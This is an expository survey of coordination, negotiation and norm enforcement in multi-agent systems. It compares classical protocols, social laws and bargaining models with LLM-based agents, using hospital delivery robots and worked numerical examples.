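# Coordination and norm enforcement in multi-agent systems, classical and LLM-based

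## What coordination, negotiation and norms mean among software agents

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that act in a shared environment. An agent is a program that perceives its environment and acts on it to pursue goals without step-by-step direction. One company may run all the agents, as in a warehouse fleet, or each may have a different owner, as in an online market. In both cases the agents can collide, compete for the same resources and break rules that others rely on.

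Computer scientists have worked on these problems since the 1980s, mostly by writing preferences, rules and protocols into the agents in a form that a machine can check. A protocol is a fixed specification of which messages agents may send and in what order. Many developers now build agents on large language models (LLMs) instead, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict how a text continues. These agents interact largely in ordinary language, and they get their rules from written instructions and training. Researchers disagree about how many of the older methods these agents still need.

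### Three robots and a corridor

Suppose three delivery robots work on one hospital floor. They share a corridor wide enough for two to pass, except at a doorway that fits only one. They also share a charging point that serves one robot at a time.

Two robots that reach a doorway together have a coordination problem. It hardly matters which goes first, provided they do not collide or wait for each other forever. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston, defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. By this definition, if nothing one robot does affects another, there is nothing to coordinate. In the survey's example, three workers in a workshop need the same machine, and they can use it in order of arrival, work in preassigned time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. The robots could use any of these methods to decide which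 goes first.

Sharing the charger is harder than sharing the doorway. If two robots arrive with low batteries, whichever one waits will miss deliveries. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, describe negotiation as an attempt by agents with conflicting interests and a desire to cooperate to agree on how to divide scarce resources. The robots might agree that one charges first for ten minutes and, in return, takes one of the other's parcels. Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination also covers this case, since agents with opposed interests still have dependencies to manage. Negotiation is worth naming separately because these agents have more reason to hide information from each other. A robot gains little by misreporting when it reached the doorway, but one that needs the charger may gain a good deal by overstating how empty its battery is.

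Now the third robot parks across the corridor to unload, and nothing can get past. The hospital could deal with each such incident as it happens, but it is simpler to adopt a norm that no robot blocks the corridor. A norm is a shared standard that makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden for members of a group, and this one applies to all three robots and any added later. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) places norms in social reality, alongside money and ownership, which exist only because a group jointly treats them as existing. An individual alone in its environment can form habits but not norms. Norms do not physically constrain agents, so a robot can still block the corridor when a norm forbids it. The 2007 research seminar *Normative Multi-agent Systems*, held at Dagstuhl in Germany, used a working definition in which agents can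 decide whether to follow the norms.

A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that a group has settled on, such as every robot keeping to the right when keeping left would work just as well. Conventions need little enforcement, because a robot that switches to the left while the others keep right only causes itself a collision. The ban on blocking is different, because a robot can gain by breaking it.

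### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose two of the robots belong to rival courier firms, and each completes ten deliveries a shift if both unload in a side bay. A robot that unloads in the corridor instead saves enough time for two extra deliveries, but the other robot completes three fewer. The table gives each robot's deliveries under the four possible combinations.

| | B uses the bay | B blocks the corridor |
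|---|---|---|
| **A uses the bay** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 12 |
| **A blocks the corridor** | A 12, B 7 | A 9, B 9 |

The delivery counts here serve as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent can compare outcomes. Whatever B does, A gets two more deliveries by blocking, 12 instead of 10 or 9 instead of 7, and the same holds for B. Two robots that each maximise their own deliveries therefore get nine each, when they could have had ten each. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. The dilemma is worse with a third robot. If every blocker reduces each other robot's deliveries by three, three blockers get six each, and any one of them still gets two more by blocking than by using the bay.

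There are two broad ways to enforce the rule against stopping in the corridor. Prevention, or regimentation, makes the forbidden action impossible. For example, the building's control system could refuse any command to stop there. A sanction is a penalty that follows a detected violation. Suppose a camera catches a share *p* of violations, and each detected violation costs the robot's owner the value of *f* deliveries. Blocking the corridor is no longer worthwhile once *p* × *f* exceeds 2, so the fine must be more than two deliveries if the camera catches every violation, and more than four if it catches half. Prevention avoids the risk of miscalculating the fine, but it also rules out stops that everyone would want, such as when a patient has fallen in the robot's path.

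The camera, the fine and the person who hears appeals make up an institution, a set of roles, rules and enforcement procedures that exists outside any single agent. Institutions work well only when something ensures compliance with them (contribution to the 2009 seminar abstracts of Boella, Noriega and colleagues).

If one firm owned both robots, it could remove the dilemma by scoring each robot on their combined total, which is 20 when both use the bay, 19 when one blocks and 18 when both block. The remaining question would be whether the robots do what their owner specified.

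### Classical agents

A classical agent has beliefs, goals, preferences and rules that its designers wrote out explicitly. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses "classical" more broadly, for every system without a large foundation model, including agents that learn their behaviour by trial and error. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing norms because it covers only agents whose rules a person can read.

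The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning. Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave it a compact form in *BDI Agents*. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are the objectives it might pursue. Intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that desires may conflict but intentions have to be consistent. The agent repeatedly reads new events, generates options, selects some to add to its intentions, carries out a step, and then drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve. For example, a robot might believe its battery is at 15 per cent and desire both to deliver a parcel and to recharge. It might then adopt the intention to recharge, drive towards the charger,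 and drop that intention on learning that the charger has broken down.

Rao and Georgeff argued that agents need intentions as a compromise between working out the best action afresh at every moment and never reconsidering. The world may change while an agent is still calculating, and an agent that never reconsiders will carry on with plans that have already failed. An agent with an intention keeps it until some stated condition ends it. Their example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent responsible for the landing sequence kept to its chosen order until all the aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed the next one could make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. Keeping to intentions also helps coordination, because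 other agents can plan around them.

### LLM agents

An LLM agent uses a large language model to make decisions, and developers add a few standard parts around the model. A system prompt holds the standing written instructions ("You deliver parcels on the third floor. Never block the corridor."). Memory holds recent messages and observations, along with records the agent can retrieve later, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Tools are functions the model can call, such as one that looks up a room or sends the robot to a bay. An ordinary program runs the agent in a loop. It combines the instructions, the relevant memory and the latest sensor reports into one text, and the model returns either a message or a tool call. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. The model usually leaves steering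 the wheels to separate controllers. Wang and colleagues describe such systems as generating high-level actions and leaving fine control to those controllers.

The parts line up fairly well with the older design. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches beliefs to the agent's memory and picture of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls. This mapping helps designers, but it hides a difference. A classical agent's belief is an entry that someone can look up and correct. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a language model has no equivalent way of taking in a new fact permanently. A fact in the prompt affects the current session but doesn't change the model, and retraining is slow and expensive. Likewise, a rule against blocking the corridor has to be in the prompt each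 time the model acts, or training has to have instilled something close to it, in which case nobody can look up the rule in the model.

### Where the two approaches part

In September 2025, Bădică and colleagues compared classical and LLM-based multi-agent systems. Their paper is a reflection on the literature with no new experiments, so it is useful for identifying where the approaches differ but doesn't show which works better.

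| Problem | Classical agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding clashes | Protocols, locks, schedules and conventions fixed in advance | Agents infer from the conversation what to leave to others |
| Sharing work | Protocols such as the contract net, in which agents bid for tasks | A common goal in the system prompt, then discussion |
| Conflicts of interest | Utility functions and structured offers | Persuasion, concessions and appeals to fairness |
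| Stating norms | Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition | System prompts and training |
| Enforcing norms | Monitors, and sanctions by an authority or by other agents | Training beforehand, then self-correction |

At the doorway, a classical robot requests a lock and waits until it holds one. An LLM robot might announce "I'm going through now", and the others would wait because they understood the sentence. The agents need no common message format and can handle messages that no designer foresaw. Bădică and colleagues note that this approach is not guaranteed to work, because it depends on how clearly the agents write and how similarly they interpret what they read. They also see a lack of experimental evidence that agents will cooperate consistently when a prompt tells them they are a team.

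A classical robot negotiating over a charger can score every possible deal and reject any that scores lower than waiting. An LLM robot's preferences may be just a sentence in its prompt about valuing good relations over a quick win. This lets it propose trades that nobody had thought to score, such as a parcel for ten minutes of charge, but also makes it hard to predict which deals it will accept.

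Norms differ the most between classical and LLM-based agents. A monitor can test each action against a norm written in logic, such as "forbidden to stop while in the corridor". If a prompt instead tells a robot not to "block" the corridor, the effect depends on what the model has learned about that word. The model might sensibly let the robot pause for a passing trolley, or carelessly let it unload for a minute because the corridor looked empty. Enforcement also changes when an LLM agent practises self-correction, which means checking its own draft or plan against its instructions and revising it. The same model may then both break a rule and judge whether the rule was broken. If it misread the rule when it made the plan, it may well misread it again when it checks.

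The table makes the division look cleaner than it is. A hospital could also fine an LLM robot's owner, and Bădică and colleagues themselves treat constitutional AI, in which a model corrects itself against a written list of principles, as a blend of the two traditions. They also cite Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues, who argue that many LLM systems described as multi-agent barely qualify as such. Developers often tune the models to answer a user's requests rather than to deal with other agents, so the models can perform poorly when they have to work out what another agent believes or intends.

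### Three positions

One response is to keep the rules explicit. If the corridor rules are formal and the robots follow them, a designer can prove that gridlock never occurs, and after an accident an investigator can see which rule failed. But someone has to foresee the situations and write rules for them in terms that every agent shares.

Others would rely on language and training to coordinate hospital robots, because a hospital floor constantly produces cases that no rulebook covers, and robots from different makers could communicate from the day they arrive. But running a large model for every exchange is slow and expensive, and the same prompt can draw different responses on different occasions. An occasional lapse is tolerable if it delays a parcel, but not if it blocks the route to an operating theatre.

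The remaining position combines the two, and the surveys lean towards it. Bădică and colleagues expect robust agent societies to combine formally stated principles with the contextual reasoning of language models. Wang and colleagues describe the newer systems as extending classical methods rather than replacing them, since classical methods still supply reliable low-level control and theoretical guarantees. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* describes a version in which the model may propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding architecture adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules. For example, an LLM robot could interpret a nurse's request and suggest a route, while a plain lock would still control when it may enter the doorway.

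Joining the two is hard. Wang and colleagues point to a mismatch between high-level reasoning and low-level control, which run at different speeds and work with different kinds of meaning. The explicit part also covers only the situations its designers anticipated. For example, a lock on the doorway doesn't stop a robot from leaving its parcels on the corridor floor, which blocks the way as much as parking there would.

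## Explicit protocols for dividing work and avoiding clashes

Researchers who favour explicit rules mostly want them to govern interactions between agents. They think designers should agree on which messages an agent may send, how a task changes hands and who gives way to whom, and should publish these rules in a form that anyone can check against a log of events. Each designer can then choose how their agent makes decisions. A hospital could admit a robot from a new supplier without inspecting its software, as long as the robot sent the right messages and followed the traffic rules.

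By the mid-1990s the field had message languages, bidding procedures and traffic laws of this kind. Many teams now building LLM agents make little use of them, and some researchers from the older field think this is a mistake.

### A borrowed vocabulary

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in their NeurIPS position paper, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, that LLM developers have taken over the terms of multi-agent research without its foundations. The team includes Michael Wooldridge, who wrote one of the field's standard textbooks. They complain that developers script the cooperation between models, either by giving each model a role in its prompt or by having a central program, called an orchestrator, pass text from one model to the next. The environment is usually text as well, because developers assume that every participant is a language model, which leaves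 little room for a plain controller or a sensor. Researchers often report "emergent" group behaviour in such systems, but of more than 60 papers that mention it, the team found only a few with a clear way to measure it.

Their complaint about timing matters most for coordination. In a classical system the agents run concurrently, so one may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch, and designers add a queue or have the agent ask the sender to wait. LLM agents mostly run in a fixed sequence, or side by side without affecting each other. The team looked for exceptions in the literature from 2022 to 2025, more than 1,400 articles by one public collection's count, and found 22 papers that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting without waiting for a turn. Two agents that take strict turns can never reach a doorway at the same moment, so a system built this way assumes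 that such clashes don't occur.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, makes a similar complaint about the label "agentic AI". One of his examples is IBM's description of an "agentic" smart home, where a coordinating system directs separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. He thinks the new name does harm because newcomers who don't know the old one won't find the earlier literature and will spend time on problems already solved. But he grants that a language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, whereas a hard-coded BDI agent has only a fixed library of plans. He accepts free text between agents for prototypes, but expects developers to rediscover the need for structured messages as their systems grow.

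Neither paper tests whether LLM systems work better with the older foundations than without them. La Malfa and colleagues list the objections they expect, including that natural language is good enough if developers reduce the text agents exchange. They cite a method that cut the amount of text processed by 28 to 73 per cent, but say that it needs resource-intensive optimisation and that the result does not carry over to other tasks. Their argument depends largely on how good the older tools are.

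### Messages as actions

The older message languages are based on an idea from philosophy. In the 1960s J. L. Austin and John Searle pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, ordering or warning, and called these speech acts. The same words can perform different acts. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of "a car is coming", which may be information or an order to get off the road. People usually tell the difference from tone and context. An agent communication language makes the sender name the act in a separate field, the performative, so the receiver doesn't have to infer it.

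The first widely used language of this kind was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. It came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a project that the US defence research agency ARPA launched around 1990. As Botti recounts, its participants concluded that agents need to share a format for writing down knowledge, a definition of terms (an ontology) and a way of handling messages. KQML supplied the message handling. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe it as an "outer" language, with verbs such as *ask-if*, *tell* and *perform*, while a second language based on logic carries the content. A receiver can therefore recognise a question before working out what it is about.

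The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that companies and universities formed in 1996, produced a successor called FIPA-ACL. In a slightly simplified version of its notation, a hospital robot that needs the charger might send this:

```
(request
  :sender           robot-b
  :receiver         robot-a
  :content          (action robot-a (leave charger-1))
  :language         fipa-sl
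  :ontology         hospital-floor
  :protocol         fipa-request
  :conversation-id  charge-17
  :reply-by         14:05)
```

| Part of the message | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `request` | The performative: B is asking A to do something, not reporting a fact |
| `sender`, `receiver` | The participants |
| `content` | The action B wants, which is for A to leave the charger |
| `language` | The notation of the content, so that A can parse it |
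| `ontology` | The vocabulary that defines "leave" and "charger-1" |
| `protocol` | The permitted sequence of replies: A may agree or refuse, and if it agrees, it must later report success or failure |
| `conversation-id` | A label that keeps this exchange apart from others under way |
| `reply-by` | The deadline for an answer |

FIPA's message specification lists thirteen elements, and only the performative is compulsory, according to the online introduction *FIPA Compliant Agents*. A monitor can use the protocol to check whether agent A sent a permitted reply by 14:05, without any information about how A works.

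### Commitments that others can check

Agents also need to agree on what each performative means. FIPA based its definitions on Arcol, a language from France Télécom that defined messages by the agents' beliefs and intentions. In Arcol, an agent may inform another of a fact only if it believes the fact and believes that the other does not. FIPA relaxed some of these conditions but kept the approach.

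Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody can check whether an agent has followed such rules. Suppose robot A tells robot B that the charger is free, and it isn't. An investigator would have to know what A believed to determine whether it broke the standard or made an honest mistake. Most programs have no list of beliefs to inspect. Even if two programs had identical lists, the rest of their code might make them act so differently that it would be unclear whether they believed the same thing. Rival firms also have good reasons to keep their code secret.

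Arcol's conditions also exclude some ordinary messages. A seller who ends a negotiation with "so the price is five dollars" breaks them, because the buyer already knows the price. A language that requires sincerity is of little use in bargaining, where agents may gain by misleading each other.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, whatever the sender privately intends. For example, if A answers B's request with "agree", A creates a commitment to B to leave the charger by 14:10. A discharges the commitment by leaving at 14:08 and violates it by still being there at 14:11. B can also release A from it, and a protocol can let A cancel on stated terms. Some commitments are conditional, such as a seller's quote that binds only if the buyer accepts within an hour.

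A protocol then becomes a set of commitments attached to roles instead of a fixed order of messages. In Singh's example, a seller must answer requests for quotes and give every buyer the same price within a given period, and a buyer's cheque must not bounce. Agents can deal with surprises in any order as long as they meet these commitments.

Singh's objection is stronger for LLM agents, because their beliefs are even harder to inspect than a classical program's. The remedy also suits them, since it doesn't depend on an agent's internals, but it works only where someone can observe the outcome. For example, a sensor can show when a robot left the charger, but checking whether a robot kept a promise to handle a parcel carefully is much harder.

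### Dividing work by contract

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, devised a procedure for handing out tasks when no central controller knows who is free or best suited. He tried it in a simulation of sensors spread over a large area to map vehicle traffic. Some of the computers, or nodes, had processing power but no sensors, and others had sensors but little processing power, so they had to find each other. The node with a task to hand out acts as manager, and the node that takes it on becomes the contractor. The procedure has four steps:

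1. The manager broadcasts an announcement. It contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (in the simulation, having a sensor and being in the right area), the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. Idle nodes that qualify rank the announcements they have heard and bid on the one they like best. A sensor node preferred the nearest manager, so it waited until just before that manager's deadline in case a closer one appeared. Its bid listed its position and its sensors.
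3. The manager ranks the bids and sends an award, which specifies the work. It can do so before the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives early. In the simulation, managers chose a set of bidders that covered their area with a good mix of sensors.
4. The contractor does the work and sends a report, with interim reports along the way if the manager wants them.

A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. A new node can join by listening for announcements and bidding. If nobody bids, the manager can request the reason, and the nodes report that they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. The manager can then decide whether to wait or loosen its conditions.

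Smith acknowledged that, because bids are binding and a node may have several outstanding, one node can win several tasks and queue them while others are idle. Letting nodes refuse awards would prevent this but add at least one message to every transaction. He thought the protocol was best suited to problems that split into fairly large, independent tasks, where the benefit of sharing the work outweighs the effort of negotiating over it.

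The contract net can divide work poorly even when every bid is honest. Suppose robots A and B can each take one task, and their travel times in minutes are as follows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 4 | 5 |
| **Robot B** | 5 | 9 |

If the manager awards task 1 first, A wins it with a bid of 4 minutes against B's 5. Only B is then left for task 2, which takes it 9 minutes, so the total is 13. If B takes task 1 and A takes task 2, the total is 5 + 5 = 10. The first award led to a worse total because the manager compared the robots on task 1 alone. A is faster at both tasks, but only by one minute on task 1 and by four on task 2, so using A for task 2 saves more time.

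Awarding task 2 first would have given the best assignment here, but a manager cannot know that until it has seen all four bids. It could collect bids for both tasks before awarding either. Standard algorithms quickly find the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total time, even for large numbers of robots, but they need all the bids in one place, and Smith designed the protocol to work without a central agent that collects them. The robots could also save the three minutes by swapping tasks afterwards, if the protocol allows it.

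The protocol also relies on honest bids, which is reasonable when one owner runs every robot. A robot from a rival firm might bid for every job and complete only the most profitable ones. Later versions of the contract net charge a contractor a preset penalty for backing out, and auction designers have studied how to make honest bidding worthwhile.

### Laws set in advance

Even a good negotiation takes time and messages, so robots that had to negotiate every time they met would have little time for other work. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed avoiding most of these negotiations through social laws, which restrict in advance what agents may do in a given situation. They had in mind a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer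 could foresee every interaction, but if every robot keeps to the right of the path, head-on collisions cannot happen and no robot has to send a message. Such a law limits each programmer's options but lets them rely on how the other robots will behave.

They tested the idea mathematically on a square grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, where two robots in the same cell count as a collision. Their first law requires every robot to keep moving along one winding route through all the cells. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the entire grid to reach a nearby cell, which can take almost 10,000 steps when *n* is 100.

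A second law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and sets a fixed pattern of movement inside each block. The robots still plan their own routes. The law requires robots that can see into neighbouring cells, and it assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*. On a large grid, a trip that would take *t* steps if the grid were empty then takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps, which is roughly three times as long for a trip of length *n*.

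A law can also be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but no parcels would arrive. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore have the designer list focal states, which are situations that agents may need to reach, such as standing at the charger or at a particular ward. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other focal state, as long as the other agents also obey the law.

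Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve many other problems that look intractable.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a problem of law-making. The puzzle is to choose which statements are true so that every condition on a list holds, where a condition might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". In the law-making problem, an agent must pass through a row of states, one for each condition. It can pass the state for the example condition by taking an action called *x*, but only if the law bans the opposite action, *not-x*, and the other two options work the same way. A law that lets the agent reach the end of the row therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and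 computer scientists already knew that such puzzles are NP-complete.

A designer needs to find the law only once, before the robots start work, which makes the result less discouraging. Some realistic cases are also much easier. Suppose an agent's state consists of separate components, such as its position, its orientation and the position of its arm. If each component has few possible values and only a few laws affect any change in it, the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. When several laws are useful, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) suggests choosing one that restricts the agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt if their goals or abilities change.

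All of this assumes that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz listed this among the harder assumptions to relax, and left open whether agents could arrive at a law by trial and error without a designer. Tennenholtz (1998) addressed obedience and noted that when agents have different designers, some laws may be irrational to follow. For the rival courier firms, the ban on blocking the corridor is one such law, but the rule to keep right is not.

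### Why the standards did not spread

The strongest evidence against the classical position is the commercial record of its languages. KQML split into dialects, and agents from different vendors could not interpret each other's messages. FIPA's members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM, BT and Sun Microsystems, and several software platforms adopted its message language, but FIPA never gained the wide commercial support its founders hoped for. It closed in 2005, and a committee of the IEEE, an engineering association, replaced it. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between LLM agents, credits the old languages with making commitments and obligations transparent but considers their fixed vocabularies and brittle parsers a poor fit for open-ended tasks. In the hospital, for example, a robot could not warn another about a wet floor unless someone had already added wet floors to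 the ontology.

Defenders of protocols reply that the standards failed but the need for them remained. Singh expected the strongest standards to develop in markets that used agents heavily, but few such markets existed in the 1990s. Botti compares today's many incompatible LLM frameworks to the situation in the late 1990s, when researchers found that agents from different sources could hardly work together without standard interfaces. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) calls standardised protocols critical if these systems are to grow without becoming fragile. Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, observes that MCP and A2A, new standards for connecting LLM agents to tools and to each other, are spreading rapidly.

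The spread of these new standards is the best support for the reply, since it suggests that developers want common protocols once their agents have to connect. It gives less support to FIPA's more ambitious aim of giving every performative a formal meaning, because a language model can often tell from the text whether a message is a question or an order. La Malfa and colleagues would keep ordinary language for the parts of an exchange that need it, such as first contact and errors, and use structured messages for the parts a routine can handle. Two robots from different makers could then decide in ordinary language what to do about a wet floor, and book the charger in a fixed format.

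## Negotiation between agents with explicit utilities

A fixed message format lets a buyer and a seller exchange offers, but they still have to agree on a price. Classical researchers borrowed their approach from economics. If every agent's preferences are expressed as numbers and the protocol is fixed, a designer can calculate what rational agents will agree on. The designer can then look for a protocol that leads to good deals and gives no agent a reason to lie.

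Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin set out this programme for software agents in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). IFAAMAS (2026), the foundation behind the field's main conference, chose the book for an Influential Paper Award and noted that much earlier research had assumed agents with a common goal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin instead pictured engineers from rival companies meeting to agree on how their products will negotiate. Each engineer controls only one agent, so the standard has to work even if every agent looks after its own owner. The engineers would want the standard to be efficient, so that no other deal would help one agent without hurting another, and stable, so that no agent gains by switching strategy.

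### The price of one sale

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller values it at 60. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 40. Without a deal both gain nothing.

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), looked for a rule that meets four reasonable conditions. It should leave no possible gains unclaimed, treat the agents alike if their positions are alike, and not depend on the units in which each measures utility. Removing deals that the agents would not have chosen should also leave the outcome unchanged. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the two agents' gains. If a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller values it at 60, the product (100 − *p*)(*p* − 60) is 300 at a price of 90, 375 at 85 and 400 at 80, its maximum,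 so the predicted price is 80.

The condition about unavailable deals is open to dispute. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose a regulation caps the price at 85. Nash's price stays at 80, since the cap only removes prices that the agents would not have chosen. But the seller can now gain at most 25, while the buyer can still gain up to 40, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's price falls to about 75.4. Engineers who want a "fair" standard would have to choose between the two principles.

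*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash's solution leaves out. Two agents take turns making offers, which the other accepts or refuses. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a gain by a discount factor. If the factor is 0.9 for both agents, a gain of 20 is worth 18 if it comes one round later.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that a proposer can secure. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, so refusing is worth 0.9*x* to it. It will accept any offer of at least that much, so the proposer offers exactly 0.9*x* and keeps the rest. This gives *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, so *x* = 1/1.9, or about 0.53, which is about 21 of the surplus of 40. A seller who proposes first therefore asks for about 81, which the buyer accepts at once, and a buyer who proposes first offers about 79.

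More patient agents get larger shares. If the proposer's discount factor is *d*₁ and the other agent's is *d*₂, the proposer's share is (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). If the buyer's factor drops to 0.8 and the seller's stays at 0.9, a seller who proposes first gets a price of nearly 89. If the two agents are equally patient, the price approaches Nash's 80 as their shared factor approaches 1.

The prediction can be very sensitive to how much each agent loses by waiting. Rubinstein also considered agents that lose a fixed amount per round. If the seller loses 1 per round and the buyer loses 2, a seller who proposes first gets the entire surplus, for a price of 100. If these losses are swapped, the same seller gets a price of only 61. The predictions are safer for programs built to maximise a utility function than for people. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning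 and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome, and that players tended to refuse unequal offers.

### Conceding step by step

Rubinstein's agents settle on the first offer. The monotonic concession protocol is closer to how people usually imagine bargaining, where each side opens with an offer that favors itself and then makes concessions. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the version for two agents. Both make an offer at the same time. In each later round, each agent either improves its offer for the other side or repeats it. They reach a deal when either agent values the other's offer at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end without a deal.

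The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule in 1930 for who should concede. Each agent calculates

(utility of its own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of its own offer.

In the Zeuthen strategy, each agent's loss from giving in is divided by its loss if the talks failed. The agent with the smaller ratio has relatively more to lose from failure, so it concedes just enough that the other agent must concede next. If the ratios are equal, both concede.

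Suppose the seller asks for 95 and the buyer bids 70. The seller would gain 35 from its own offer and 10 from the buyer's, so its figure is 25/35. The buyer would gain 30 from its own offer and 5 from the seller's, so its figure is 25/30. The table shows how the talks proceed if prices are whole numbers.

| Ask | Bid | Seller's figure | Buyer's figure | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70 | 0.71 | 0.83 | Seller, to 89 |
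| 89 | 70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | Buyer, to 72 |
| 89 | 72 | 0.59 | 0.61 | Seller, to 87 |
| 87 | 72 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Buyer, to 74 |

They continue in steps of two and agree on 80, which is Nash's price again. The prices match because Zeuthen's rule means, after some algebra, that the agent whose offer has the smaller product of gains must concede. At the start, the product is 35 × 5 = 175 for the seller's offer and 10 × 30 = 300 for the buyer's, so the seller concedes first. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected Zeuthen's theory to Nash's.

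Endriss (2006) explains in *Bilateral Negotiation* that Zeuthen's rule is only almost stable. If both agents are equally willing to risk conflict just before the end, both should concede, but either would do better to stand firm and let the other concede. A bigger practical problem is that the agents need to know each other's utilities. Endriss calls this a typical assumption in game theory that does not always suit multi-agent systems. If the agents are negotiating only over price, the seller knows that any lower ask is a concession, but if they are also negotiating over delivery and a warranty, it may not know whether the buyer would prefer its new offer to the old one.

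### Rules under which lies don't pay

Agents that have to report their utilities may lie. A buyer who claims to value the item at 90 instead of 100 lowers Nash's price from 80 to 75. Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied similar lies about workloads and found that changing the form of the deal could make some of these lies useless.

In one example, two agents deliver letters along a circular road that is eight units long. Agent 1 has a letter for a house one unit from the post office and another for a house three units away in the opposite direction. Agent 2 has a letter for the house on the far side of the circle. Working alone, each would travel eight units, but one agent could deliver all three letters in a single eight-unit trip. Honest agents toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, so each expects to travel four units.

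Suppose agent 1 hides the letter for the nearby house. It then appears to need to travel only six units for its own work, so agent 2 cannot expect it to accept a trip of eight. The only deal left is for agent 2 to deliver the other two letters. Agent 1 then delivers the hidden letter and travels two units instead of an expected four.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is to have one agent do all the declared work, chosen by a weighted coin toss whose odds maximise the product of the agents' expected savings. If agent 1 hides its letter, it now has a 3/8 chance of making the full eight-unit trip, and otherwise still travels two units to deliver the hidden letter. On average it travels 8 × 3/8 + 2 × 5/8 = 4.25 units, more than the four it would expect to travel if it declared the letter.

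Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, proved that no agent can gain by lying under these all-or-nothing deals if the problem is "concave", meaning that adding a task to a list never raises the cost by more than adding it to a subset of that list would. For example, suppose two agents have faxes to send and pay only for each connection. Another fax to London is free if London is already on an agent's list, and otherwise adds the same charge however many other cities are on the list.

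Delivery routes are often not concave. An agent can invent a letter to an address that adds no distance to its own route but would lengthen a joint trip covering both agents' letters. It can use this letter to avoid the joint trip, and write it on the spot if it has to produce it. The guarantee against lying therefore depends on the structure of the task. *Protocols for Negotiation in literature* lists other simplifying assumptions behind the book's wider analysis: agents ignore future negotiations, all have the same costs, and cannot pay each other.

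### Auctions for one item and for bundles

Payments make honesty easier to secure. Suppose the seller finds two more buyers, who value the item at 90 and 75. In a second-price auction, each buyer submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the first buyer wins and pays 90.

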